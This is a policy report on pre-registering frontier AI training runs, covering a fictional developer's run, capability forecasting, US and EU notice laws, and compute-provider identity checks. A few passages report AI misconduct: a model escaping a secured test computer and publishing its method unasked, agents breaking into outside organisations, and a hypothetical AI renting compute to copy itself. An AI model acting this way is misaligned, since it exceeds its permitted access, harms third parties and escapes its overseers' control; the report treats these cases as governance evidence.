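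Larkfield also forecasts that the finished model will solve 60% of the problems in a named hacking test, with a likely range of 50 to 70%. Under its safety plan, a score of 80% means that nobody may use the model, even inside the company, until the weights have stronger protection. Larkfield promises to test the model at the end of pretraining, halfway through reinforcement learning and on completion. A government testing team reserves the first two weeks of June.

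Training starts on schedule, and pretraining ends on 9 May with a slightly better score than Larkfield expected. On 18 May, halfway through the planned reinforcement learning, the model scores 66%, already above the central forecast for the finished model. Because the score is still climbing, the managers decide on 20 May to extend this stage from 3 × 10²⁵ to 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run will now use 30% more compute than Larkfield declared.

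A registration rule has to state when such a change requires an update. McKernon and colleagues would have developers review their registry entries twice a year, but Larkfield's run could begin and end between two reviews. Their rule for new versions is more useful here, as it would require a full new entry when a new version exceeds the registered model by 20% in size, compute or data. Applied to a run in progress, the same margin would set Larkfield's limit at 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

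The government gets earlier notice if the duty to file an update begins when the developer plans to exceed the limit, rather than when its chips do. Larkfield's chips will reach the limit of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 13 June, nine days before the extended run ends. If the duty begins with the decision, the government learns of it a month before the end. Larkfield files its update on 21 May and explains that it is adding training, because an overshoot caused by a crash and restart would be much weaker evidence of the model's abilities.

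| | Filed 1 February | Updated 21 May | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.95 × 10²⁶ | 1.95 × 10²⁶ |
| Completion | 27 May | 22 June | 22 June |
| Hacking test | 60% (50–70%) | 75% (65–85%) | 84% |

The government team moves its booking to late June. Because the new range includes 80%, Larkfield starts strengthening protection of its weights in May and has finished by the time the final score makes this compulsory.

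The original forecast was 24 points too low. To find out why, Larkfield tests a copy of the model that it saved on 27 May, when the run had used the compute first declared. The copy scores 73%, so the forecast was already 13 points too low at the declared compute, and the extra training added the other 11 points. Without the saved copy, Larkfield could have blamed the whole error on its change of plan.

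Tests during a run can also give false reassurance. Epoch AI describes an early internal version of Claude Mythos Preview that was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and a much stronger version that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anyone who relied on tests of the early version would have underestimated the model that Anthropic's partners received.

### Forecasts as a basis for accountability

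Belfield argues that a written forecast makes a company more accountable because others can later compare the forecast with the finished model. But how well can a developer forecast a model before training it?

Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but an authority wants to know whether it can, say, break into a network. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores rose smoothly as text prediction improved. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or fell. Small changes in method also affected the results. Scores on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another. Lourie, Hu and Cho used existing data from research models, many of them small, and accept that better techniques may overcome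 these problems.

Later results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple law if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports, for one family of models and one benchmark, that forecasts were useful when based on models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. By that rule, Larkfield would need a trial model of at least 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of its declared total, which it could easily train.

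The method in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard approach. It uses the model's scores from earlier in training, so it would help more with an update in May than with the filing in February.

Frontier developers rarely keep conditions as steady as they are in these experiments. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), text prediction corresponds closely to ability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, but a developer may well change its data between generations. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can also shift performance substantially without any change in pretraining compute. Larkfield's extension was a change of this kind.

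*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods of forecasting capabilities on past models. The best method started from a model's release date and had a typical error of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the best method that started from training compute. This is a slight problem for registration, because an authority may learn as much about a model's abilities from its completion date as from its FLOP figure.

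They then used release dates to forecast results on tests that no model had yet mastered. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, they expected the best systems to reach 90% around March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, so this forecast was about right. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they expected 66% in January 2026 and 90% around December. But Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 89% when Anthropic tested it on 35 of the 40 challenges, and Mythos Preview solved all 35. The forecast was about a year too slow for hacking, a skill that worries governments.

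The UK government's AI Security Institute had similar trouble. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and it later revised this to 4.7 months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

These forecasters were outsiders, and a developer knows more. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was above the trend of its own earlier models, and credited this to advances by its researchers that it keeps secret. Someone who knew of those advances might have forecast the jump, which is a good reason to ask the developer. Anthropic also writes that "early indications" in training pointed to very strong capabilities. It does not say what it expected before the run began, so outsiders cannot judge whether the jump surprised the company. With a filing, at least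 the government could have judged this.

A missed forecast is a poor basis for punishment. If the authority fined Larkfield for being 24 points out, the company would learn to file a range of 20 to 95%, or to declare every model dangerous. The authority can more reasonably hold the company to what it controls, such as running the tests and giving evaluators the weeks it promised, updating the filing on time, and protecting the weights at 80%. A result outside the forecast range would be a reason to repeat the risk assessment. After several filings, officials could also check whether a company's ranges contained the results as often as they should.

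Even this requires the developer to name the test in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the rules define which capabilities developers must report and how to test for them, and notes that the 2023 US executive order never required particular tests. It also recommends that developers report a capability well before it reaches the level that would require them to stop. The size of the errors above supports a wide margin, since Larkfield's forecast would have been 13 points too low even if Larkfield had kept to its plan.

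### Registering the model at release

Model registries avoid most of this guesswork because developers register a model once it is finished. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed one a month after Anthropic's comment. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, and it would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Customers could ask for evidence of registration, which would give developers a commercial reason to comply.

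Hadfield and colleagues wanted governments to learn who was training the most advanced models. But their ban applies only to deployment and use, so it would not stop a company from training a model and keeping it for itself.

McKernon and colleagues, whose group includes Hadfield, considered earlier registration and decided against it for now. A developer that files early cannot assess the model's capabilities or state how much compute fine-tuning will use. It would also have to file for models it never releases, such as some in the GPT-3 family. They instead propose that developers submit test results, the actual compute used at each stage, and a summary of how they monitor the model after release. Larkfield would have entered the correct figures, 1.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 84%, and would never have needed to update them.

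They accept that an AI model could do harm before release, and they note that US companies must register drugs before clinical trials, pesticides before manufacture and nuclear facilities from the design phase. In the long term they want governments to have insight into models during development too, but they say this would take much more government infrastructure and cooperation from developers.

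Pre-registration gives a government time to arrange tests and warn the operators of vulnerable systems. It would let the government learn of Larkfield's model 20 weeks before completion, whereas under a release registry the government might learn of it the day before the public does, too late to do either.

It also reveals that a model exists while only its developer is using it. Anthropic made the first version of Mythos Preview available to its own staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. In one test, researchers told an early version to try to escape from a secured computer. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic eventually gave the model to a limited group of partners instead of the general public, so a registry that covers only public deployment might never have included it.

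Internal use matters more as developers use models to speed up AI research. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know about systems capable of automating this research before anyone builds them. Otherwise, it warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing that it existed. Officials can learn from a filing made before training that such a model is coming, but little about what the company later does with it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends disclosing information about a model's capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. The developer could add this information to its filing when training ends.

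The third advantage of registering a run in advance is that it can help prevent theft. Developers save copies of the weights throughout a run, so there are weights worth stealing long before release. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A security agency that knows where and when a run will take place can help protect it from the first day, whereas a release registry would inform the agency too late. However, a government list of forthcoming runs would itself attract spies.

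A government could require two filings: a short one before training, with the plans, the cluster, the security measures and a rough forecast, and a full one with measured results when training ends. Tying the second deadline to the end of training, rather than to release, would keep officials informed about models that are deployed internally but have not been released. Officials would then have accurate figures for the model and a record of what its developer had expected, though some filings would be for runs that fail.

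## Laws that have required notice of training runs

The United States and the European Union have both required developers to disclose large training runs, but neither has required the full plan that Anthropic and Belfield describe. The American requirement lasted from early 2024 until January 2025. The European requirement began in August 2025 and requires much less. California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers, but these laws do not require developers to announce training runs.

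### The American reporting duty

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The order used this term for broadly capable models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could be seriously dangerous, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon.

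These companies had to keep the government informed about three things:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

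Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second separately had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A developer could therefore have to report a training run but not the cluster used for it. Larkfield, the fictional developer whose 50,000 chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, would have had to report its run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But if its chips work at 40% of their theoretical maximum, the cluster's maximum is 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is below the reporting threshold.

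On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began by sending a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey reached only companies that officials already knew about.

### The proposal for quarterly notices

In September 2024 the Bureau proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to replace this one-off survey with quarterly reporting. Anyone in the United States who planned a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP within the next six months would email the Bureau on the next 15th of January, April, July or October. The Bureau would reply with questions on the topics listed in the order, and on anything else that concerned the model's safety and reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, then 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an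 unclear one.

The notice requirement is a workable form of pre-registration. Larkfield decided on its run in November and planned to start on 1 March, so it would have had to notify the Bureau on 15 January. If the Bureau's questions had arrived a week later, Larkfield's answers would have been due on 21 February, eight days before training began.

But if Larkfield had made its decision on 20 January, its first notice would not have been due until 15 April, more than six weeks into the run. If the questions again took a week to arrive, its answers would have been due on 22 May, five days before the run's planned end. A company with chips already in place could have timed a short run to begin and end between two filing dates. Requiring companies to notify the Bureau a fixed number of days before a run starts would have prevented this.

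The proposed rule also set its threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations per training *run*, whereas the order had set it per *model*. Read literally, the rule would have let a developer avoid filing by splitting a run in two.

Its rules for companies with nothing to report were better designed. A company that had filed once would have had to report every quarter for the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. Officials would therefore have noticed a missing report, and a company that wanted to hide a run would have had to make a false statement rather than simply not file.

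Reporting would have taken little time. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on their answers. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. The law prohibited officials from publishing the answers unless the president decided that secrecy would harm national defence.

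### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law on training runs, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to supply the country's defence. The Act allows the government to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of industry's capabilities. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run, but the threat of prison might deter its managers.

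A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that Biden drew his authority for the reporting rules from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era defence law, although broader worries about AI's effects on society had driven his executive order. Critics of the order argued that Congress had meant the Act for factories and supplies, and had not given presidents a general power to supervise software.

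The Bureau answered in its 2024 proposal that makers of military vehicles, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI. To keep these industries competitive, it said, the government needed to know which companies were building the most capable models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable them. The government also needed to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who used such models.

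This argument is convincing for some of the questions. Questions about who is training a large model and how well they protect it are close to what Commerce asks in its ordinary surveys of important industries. A test of whether a chatbot helps amateurs make bioweapons is harder to justify as a study of industrial capacity, though the Act's wording on information is broad. No court settled the matter.

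The reporting duty also rested on an executive order, which a new president could revoke. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The proposed rule was still unfinished and lost its purpose when the order was rescinded. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not finalised in November 2024. Trump's 2026 order on frontier models provides for voluntary government review and does not restore the reporting duty.

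### The European two-week rule

The EU's notice requirement is in legislation, which is hard to undo. Article 51 of the AI Act sets the threshold for presumed systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses this threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*, AI Act website).

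The second trigger makes early notice possible. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expects companies to estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining starts and, if the estimate is above the threshold, to notify the Commission within two weeks. A company whose estimate is lower must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use, and notify the Commission if it later finds that the model will cross the threshold.

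Suppose Larkfield's managers approve the budget on 20 November, knowing that the run will use about 15 times the threshold amount. Its notice is due on 4 December, almost three months before training starts. But if Larkfield says it could not estimate the amount properly until it settled the dataset's size on 25 February, the notice is due on 11 March, ten days into the run. The deadline depends on when the company knew the run would exceed the threshold, which outsiders find hard to date, so there is no fixed interval between the notice and the start of training.

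Even the narrowest reading of the rule would not delay the notice for long, because the largest runs cross a low threshold early. Larkfield's chips perform 10²⁵ operations in about six days. If Larkfield waited until the model had crossed the threshold and then took the full two weeks, the Commission would hear about an 87-day run on its 20th day. With a threshold of 10²⁶, it would hear on day 72.

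### What the notice contains

In its notice, a company must state the amount of computation to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at the estimate. Larkfield could meet this requirement by writing "1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP" and showing the multiplication. Article 52 does not require a start date, a location, a safety plan or a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

A company must give more information only if it wants to escape the classification by arguing that its model, although above the threshold, does not pose systemic risk. The company then bears the burden of proof. In its guidelines, the Commission tells the company to include the capabilities it has measured or expects, such as test scores forecast from scaling laws, and strongly advises it to also describe the model's design, size and training data. Promising good safeguards does not help, because the Commission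 considers that a model with safeguards still has risks that need managing. The company's other duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

Oddly, this means the Commission learns the most about models that their developers consider harmless, because a developer that accepts the classification only has to report one number.

Article 52 also does not require developers to correct the number later. When Larkfield extends its run from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it does not have to send a second notice. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pretraining starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so even a much stronger version made by months of reinforcement learning does not count as a new model. The developer has a separate, more demanding duty to reassess the model's risks throughout this lifecycle.

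If a company ignores Article 52, the Commission can designate its model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, and the stricter duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also fine the company. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

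### Models that never reach the European market

The AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its definition of these models excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping" before they are placed on the market. A developer that trains a model only for its own use, or sells it only outside the EU, can therefore argue that it does not have to give notice.

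The duty to notify may apply to a model that the developer intends to sell in Europe but is still training. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and the wording of Article 52 supports this. The duty begins when a company knows that its model *will* cross the threshold, which would have little use if nothing before release counted. However, a company becomes a "provider" by placing a model on the market, and until then it can say that it is only doing research. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over how the law is interpreted.

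In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission is investigating both companies, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers told reporters that the research exemption excludes testing before release from the Act. If they are right, the Commission would struggle to fine a company for failing to announce a training run, at least until the model was on sale.

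### What the Commission has enforced so far

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could not punish developers for failing to notify. Developers were expected to cooperate informally with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directs companies to file through EU SEND, a confidential system that also takes incident reports, so the public cannot see how many notifications it has received.

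Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The public can learn from the list which models the strictest rules cover, but not what their developers had planned.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts that supports the AI Office. Under Article 52, a formal alert from this panel can lead the Commission to designate a model even if no one has notified the Commission about it.

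The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe. The AI Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models posed systemic risk, and asked extra questions of those whose models did. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

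OpenAI and Anthropic each handed over documents voluntarily after the summer's incidents. Constantin reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Officials have not described any request about a late or missing notice of a training run. The two-week rule is enforceable, but its limits are still untested.

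In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes. The Commission's consolidated text marks no change to the rule in Article 52.

The threshold is more likely to move, because the Commission can change it without new legislation. The news service MLex reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to spare their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. A higher threshold would relieve companies well behind the frontier. It would also make early notice depend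 more on the company's own estimate, since the largest runs would reach it later.

### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down before they began training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law applies to a developer as soon as it starts such a run, because the definition includes computation the developer intends to use. However, the developer does not have to tell the state that the run has started.

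The law instead requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

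Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state could therefore learn about a model like Mythos Preview while only the developer's staff were using it. But the model would already have been trained by then, and the summaries need not list the company's training runs.

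New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also identify themselves and their owners in a statement filed with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking supervisor. This will help the state know which companies to contact, but they will not have to register their training runs.

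Both states chose duties that apply to a company's published promises and to past events. These are easier to enforce than a duty to announce plans, because outsiders can sometimes see when a company breaks its own framework, while a state that receives no notice of training cannot tell whether there was a run to announce.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would restore a federal duty by statute, a firmer basis than an executive order. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and could not deploy a model otherwise. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

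The department could demand details of how a company trained its model. But the ban applies to deployment, and the bill does not require companies to announce a training run before it starts. A developer could finish training a model and use it internally before the ban applied.

### How the texts compare with full pre-registration

The first row of the table shows the kind of filing that Anthropic and Belfield proposed, as a standard for the others.

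| Text | Trigger | Notice before training? | Contents | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pre-registration | Planned run above a set size | Yes | Compute, dates, safety plan, security, expected capabilities | National government | Not specified | Proposed |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological models) | Yes for planned runs, but with no fixed deadline | Training plans, security, ownership of weights, test results | Commerce Department | $10,000 and a year in prison | Revoked in January 2025 |
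| Commerce's 2024 rule | Run above 10²⁶ planned within six months | Usually, depending on the quarterly date | Short notice, then answers to questions | Commerce Department | As above | Never finalised |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | 10²⁵ FLOP, reached or expected | Often, on the Commission's reading | Compute and how the company estimated it | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force |
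| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, internal-use risks | The public and the state | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | No | Safety framework, incidents, company ownership | The public and the state | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
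| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ operations | No fixed date | Information for government testing | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day (a minimum) | Not enacted |

Governments have already required developers to disclose a planned run, its computation and, for a year in the United States, the security around it. Full pre-registration would add a filing date set a fixed time before the start, a forecast of capabilities from every developer, and a plan for halting the run, all of which remain proposals. The American order came closer to this in content, while the European law is closer in timing and has much larger fines. Combining the two would require a longer form under Article 52 and a clear rule that the duty applies before a model reaches the market, but no new kind of legal power.

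## How an unregistered or misreported run could be found

A duty to announce training runs relies on developers to report them accurately. A run won't appear in the register if its developer doesn't report it or reports a figure below the threshold. To detect such a run, an authority needs evidence from somebody else. Large runs leave such evidence because they need thousands of chips bought from a seller, a building with enough electricity to run them, a team of engineers, and often a compute provider that bills the developer.

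### How many chips a run needs

The computation that a group of chips can perform is

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 100,000 such chips perform

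100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time needs about a third as many chips, roughly 32,000. A developer with fewer chips can reach the same total by running them for longer. The last column of the table assumes 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

| Length of run | Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP | Power for 10²⁶ FLOP |
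|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,600 | 96,000 | 145 megawatts |
| 90 days | 3,200 | 32,000 | 48 megawatts |
| 180 days | 1,600 | 16,000 | 24 megawatts |
| 365 days | 800 | 7,900 | 12 megawatts |

On these assumptions, 10²⁶ FLOP always takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. Chips twice as fast would halve the chip-hours and every chip count in the table, so a run at a fixed threshold becomes harder to spot as hardware improves.

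An official can use the same arithmetic to check a developer's claim. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, had not registered its run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and later claimed that the run took only 8 × 10²⁵. Its invoices cover 50,000 chips for 87 days, or 104 million chip-hours. At peak speed those chips could have performed 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so Larkfield's figure implies a utilisation of 21%. Utilisation that low would be poor engineering but is possible, so the official would have good reason to ask more questions but no proof that Larkfield had lied.

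### Why capacity does not reveal a training run

The same chips can train a model or run a finished one for customers. In 90 days, the 100,000 chips above could train one model with three times the threshold amount of computation, train three models that each use just under that amount, or only answer users' questions.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that both activities need a great deal of computation and that a provider cannot always tell which one a customer is engaged in. They add that developers refine a model through repeated attempts, so total use may be two to four times the amount used to train the model itself. If all 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP went into developing one model, training it would have taken between 0.8 and 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An official who knew exactly how many chips the company had used therefore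 still could not tell whether the model was above the threshold.

How a customer's chips are connected is a better clue. Training works best on a large cluster with fast links between the chips, and customers generally specify those links when they order. Egan and Heim also suggest studying network traffic patterns, which might separate training from serving without exposing the customer's code or data. This clue has probably become less reliable since they wrote, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce many attempts at a task, which is nearly the same work as answering users.

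Providers could learn more by inspecting a customer's computations, but their contracts generally forbid it. Some also sell "confidential compute", which technically prevents them from seeing the customer's data. Researchers have therefore looked for ways a customer could prove what its chips were doing without revealing anything else. In 2023, Egan and Heim mentioned "proof of training" and a corresponding proof for serving users, but described the second as unexplored.

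Belfield describes a simpler proposal that Shavit made in 2023. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Because the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, this would expose a company that claimed a cluster was idle but not one that claimed it was serving customers, which is the more natural excuse.

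### A know-your-customer scheme for compute providers

A developer that rents its chips has a supplier who knows how many it used and for how long. Egan and Heim propose that the US government make use of this knowledge by requiring compute providers to run KYC checks on their largest customers. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold in total FLOP and reviews it regularly. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached.
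2. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and converts them into FLOP.
3. A customer whose order would cross the threshold goes through the checks before it gets access. If nobody knows the total in advance, the provider sets warnings at levels such as 50% and 80%. It cuts the customer off at the threshold if the checks are still incomplete.
4. The provider establishes who the customer is, from proof of incorporation, lists of directors, and the names, birth dates and nationalities of its beneficial owners. These include anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider compares the answers with government registers.
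5. The customer explains in general terms what it wants the computation for, and the provider watches for use that does not fit, such as apparent training by a customer that said it would only serve a finished model.
6. The provider reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile that the government has drawn up, and keeps records of whom it served and whom it refused.

Most of the suggested signs of high risk concern the customer's identity, such as being on a US sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern or unexplained funding. Another sign is a request for far more computation than the most advanced current models need. This sign matters most to a registry of training runs because it could alert officials to a run of unprecedented size even when identity checks on the customer find nothing wrong.

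Suppose Larkfield rents its chips month by month without declaring a total, and the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, its provider would receive the 50% warning on 29 March, four weeks after the run began, and the 80% warning on 16 April. Larkfield would reach the threshold on 27 April, a month before the planned end. But the provider does not observe utilisation directly. If it cautiously assumed the chips ran at peak speed, it would have to complete the checks by 24 March.

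Egan and Heim expected such surprises to be rare. A customer must request thousands of scarce chips in advance, and a contract worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, so the provider knows about a large order before the customer uses the chips. They also expected most customers to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. That expectation now looks doubtful at the European threshold, given the 22 models that Epoch AI could not confidently place below it.

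The scheme does not depend on pre-registration but would complement it well. Egan and Heim call the compute provider a "natural checkpoint" for any rule that applies above a compute threshold. A provider could ask for proof of registration before giving a developer access to its chips. A developer that wanted to hide a run would then have to deceive the provider as well as the government. A provider can also cut off access during a run, which a chip seller cannot do once the chips have shipped.

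Identity checks might also stop an AI model that tries to rent more computing power to copy itself. Egan and Heim raise this hypothetical case in a footnote and argue that providers should confirm that a legitimate legal entity is behind each account.

Providers have a conflict of interest because they earn money from the customers they are supposed to question. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a regulator may struggle to notice when a provider does these checks badly, since the provider understands the technology better. In banking, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Egan and Heim conclude that the authority must be willing to impose serious penalties for deliberate violations. They also expect some goodwill from providers, because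 Microsoft, one of the largest, had called for KYC in this field.

### The American proposal on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US government proposed a narrower version of this idea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identities of their foreign customers, and to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. According to companies and others who commented on an earlier notice, providers at the time normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

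The proposal would also have required providers to report the training run and identify the customer to the Commerce Department if a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have had to report such customers to their American supplier, which would have forwarded the reports to the department. The department would have decided later which technical features put a model in this class.

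The law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) explains that a provider would have had to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of gaining knowledge of it. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not have avoided reporting by choosing not to find out. If Larkfield had been a foreign company that signed a contract with an American provider on 20 November, and the contract counted as the transaction, the report would have been due on 5 December. That is before Larkfield's own filing on 1 February and almost three months before training started.

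Critics doubted that the checks would catch the right people. Some of the 21 comments on the earlier notice warned that capable attackers would get around identity checks, and others that customers would move to foreign providers. The think tank ITIF shared the government's goal, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that defects in the proposed measures would make them ineffective. The law firm Kelley Drye also pointed out that the rule would not have applied to American providers' foreign subsidiaries.

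The larger gap for a registry was that the rule did not cover American customers. It could have revealed a foreign company's run on American chips, but it could not have helped check a US developer's filing, and most of the companies Executive Order 14110 addressed were American.

The reporting of training runs under the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* rested on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, while the identity checks stemmed from an order Trump signed in January 2021. The rule's text was still a proposal when the AGORA database collected it in March 2025. California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar duty for operators of computing clusters.

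### Bills on remote access

Since then, Congress has treated cloud computing mainly as a gap in export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips over the internet. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Bureau of Industry and Security has not broadly regulated remote access. In 2025, however, the bureau warned that giving customers access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if it might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries.

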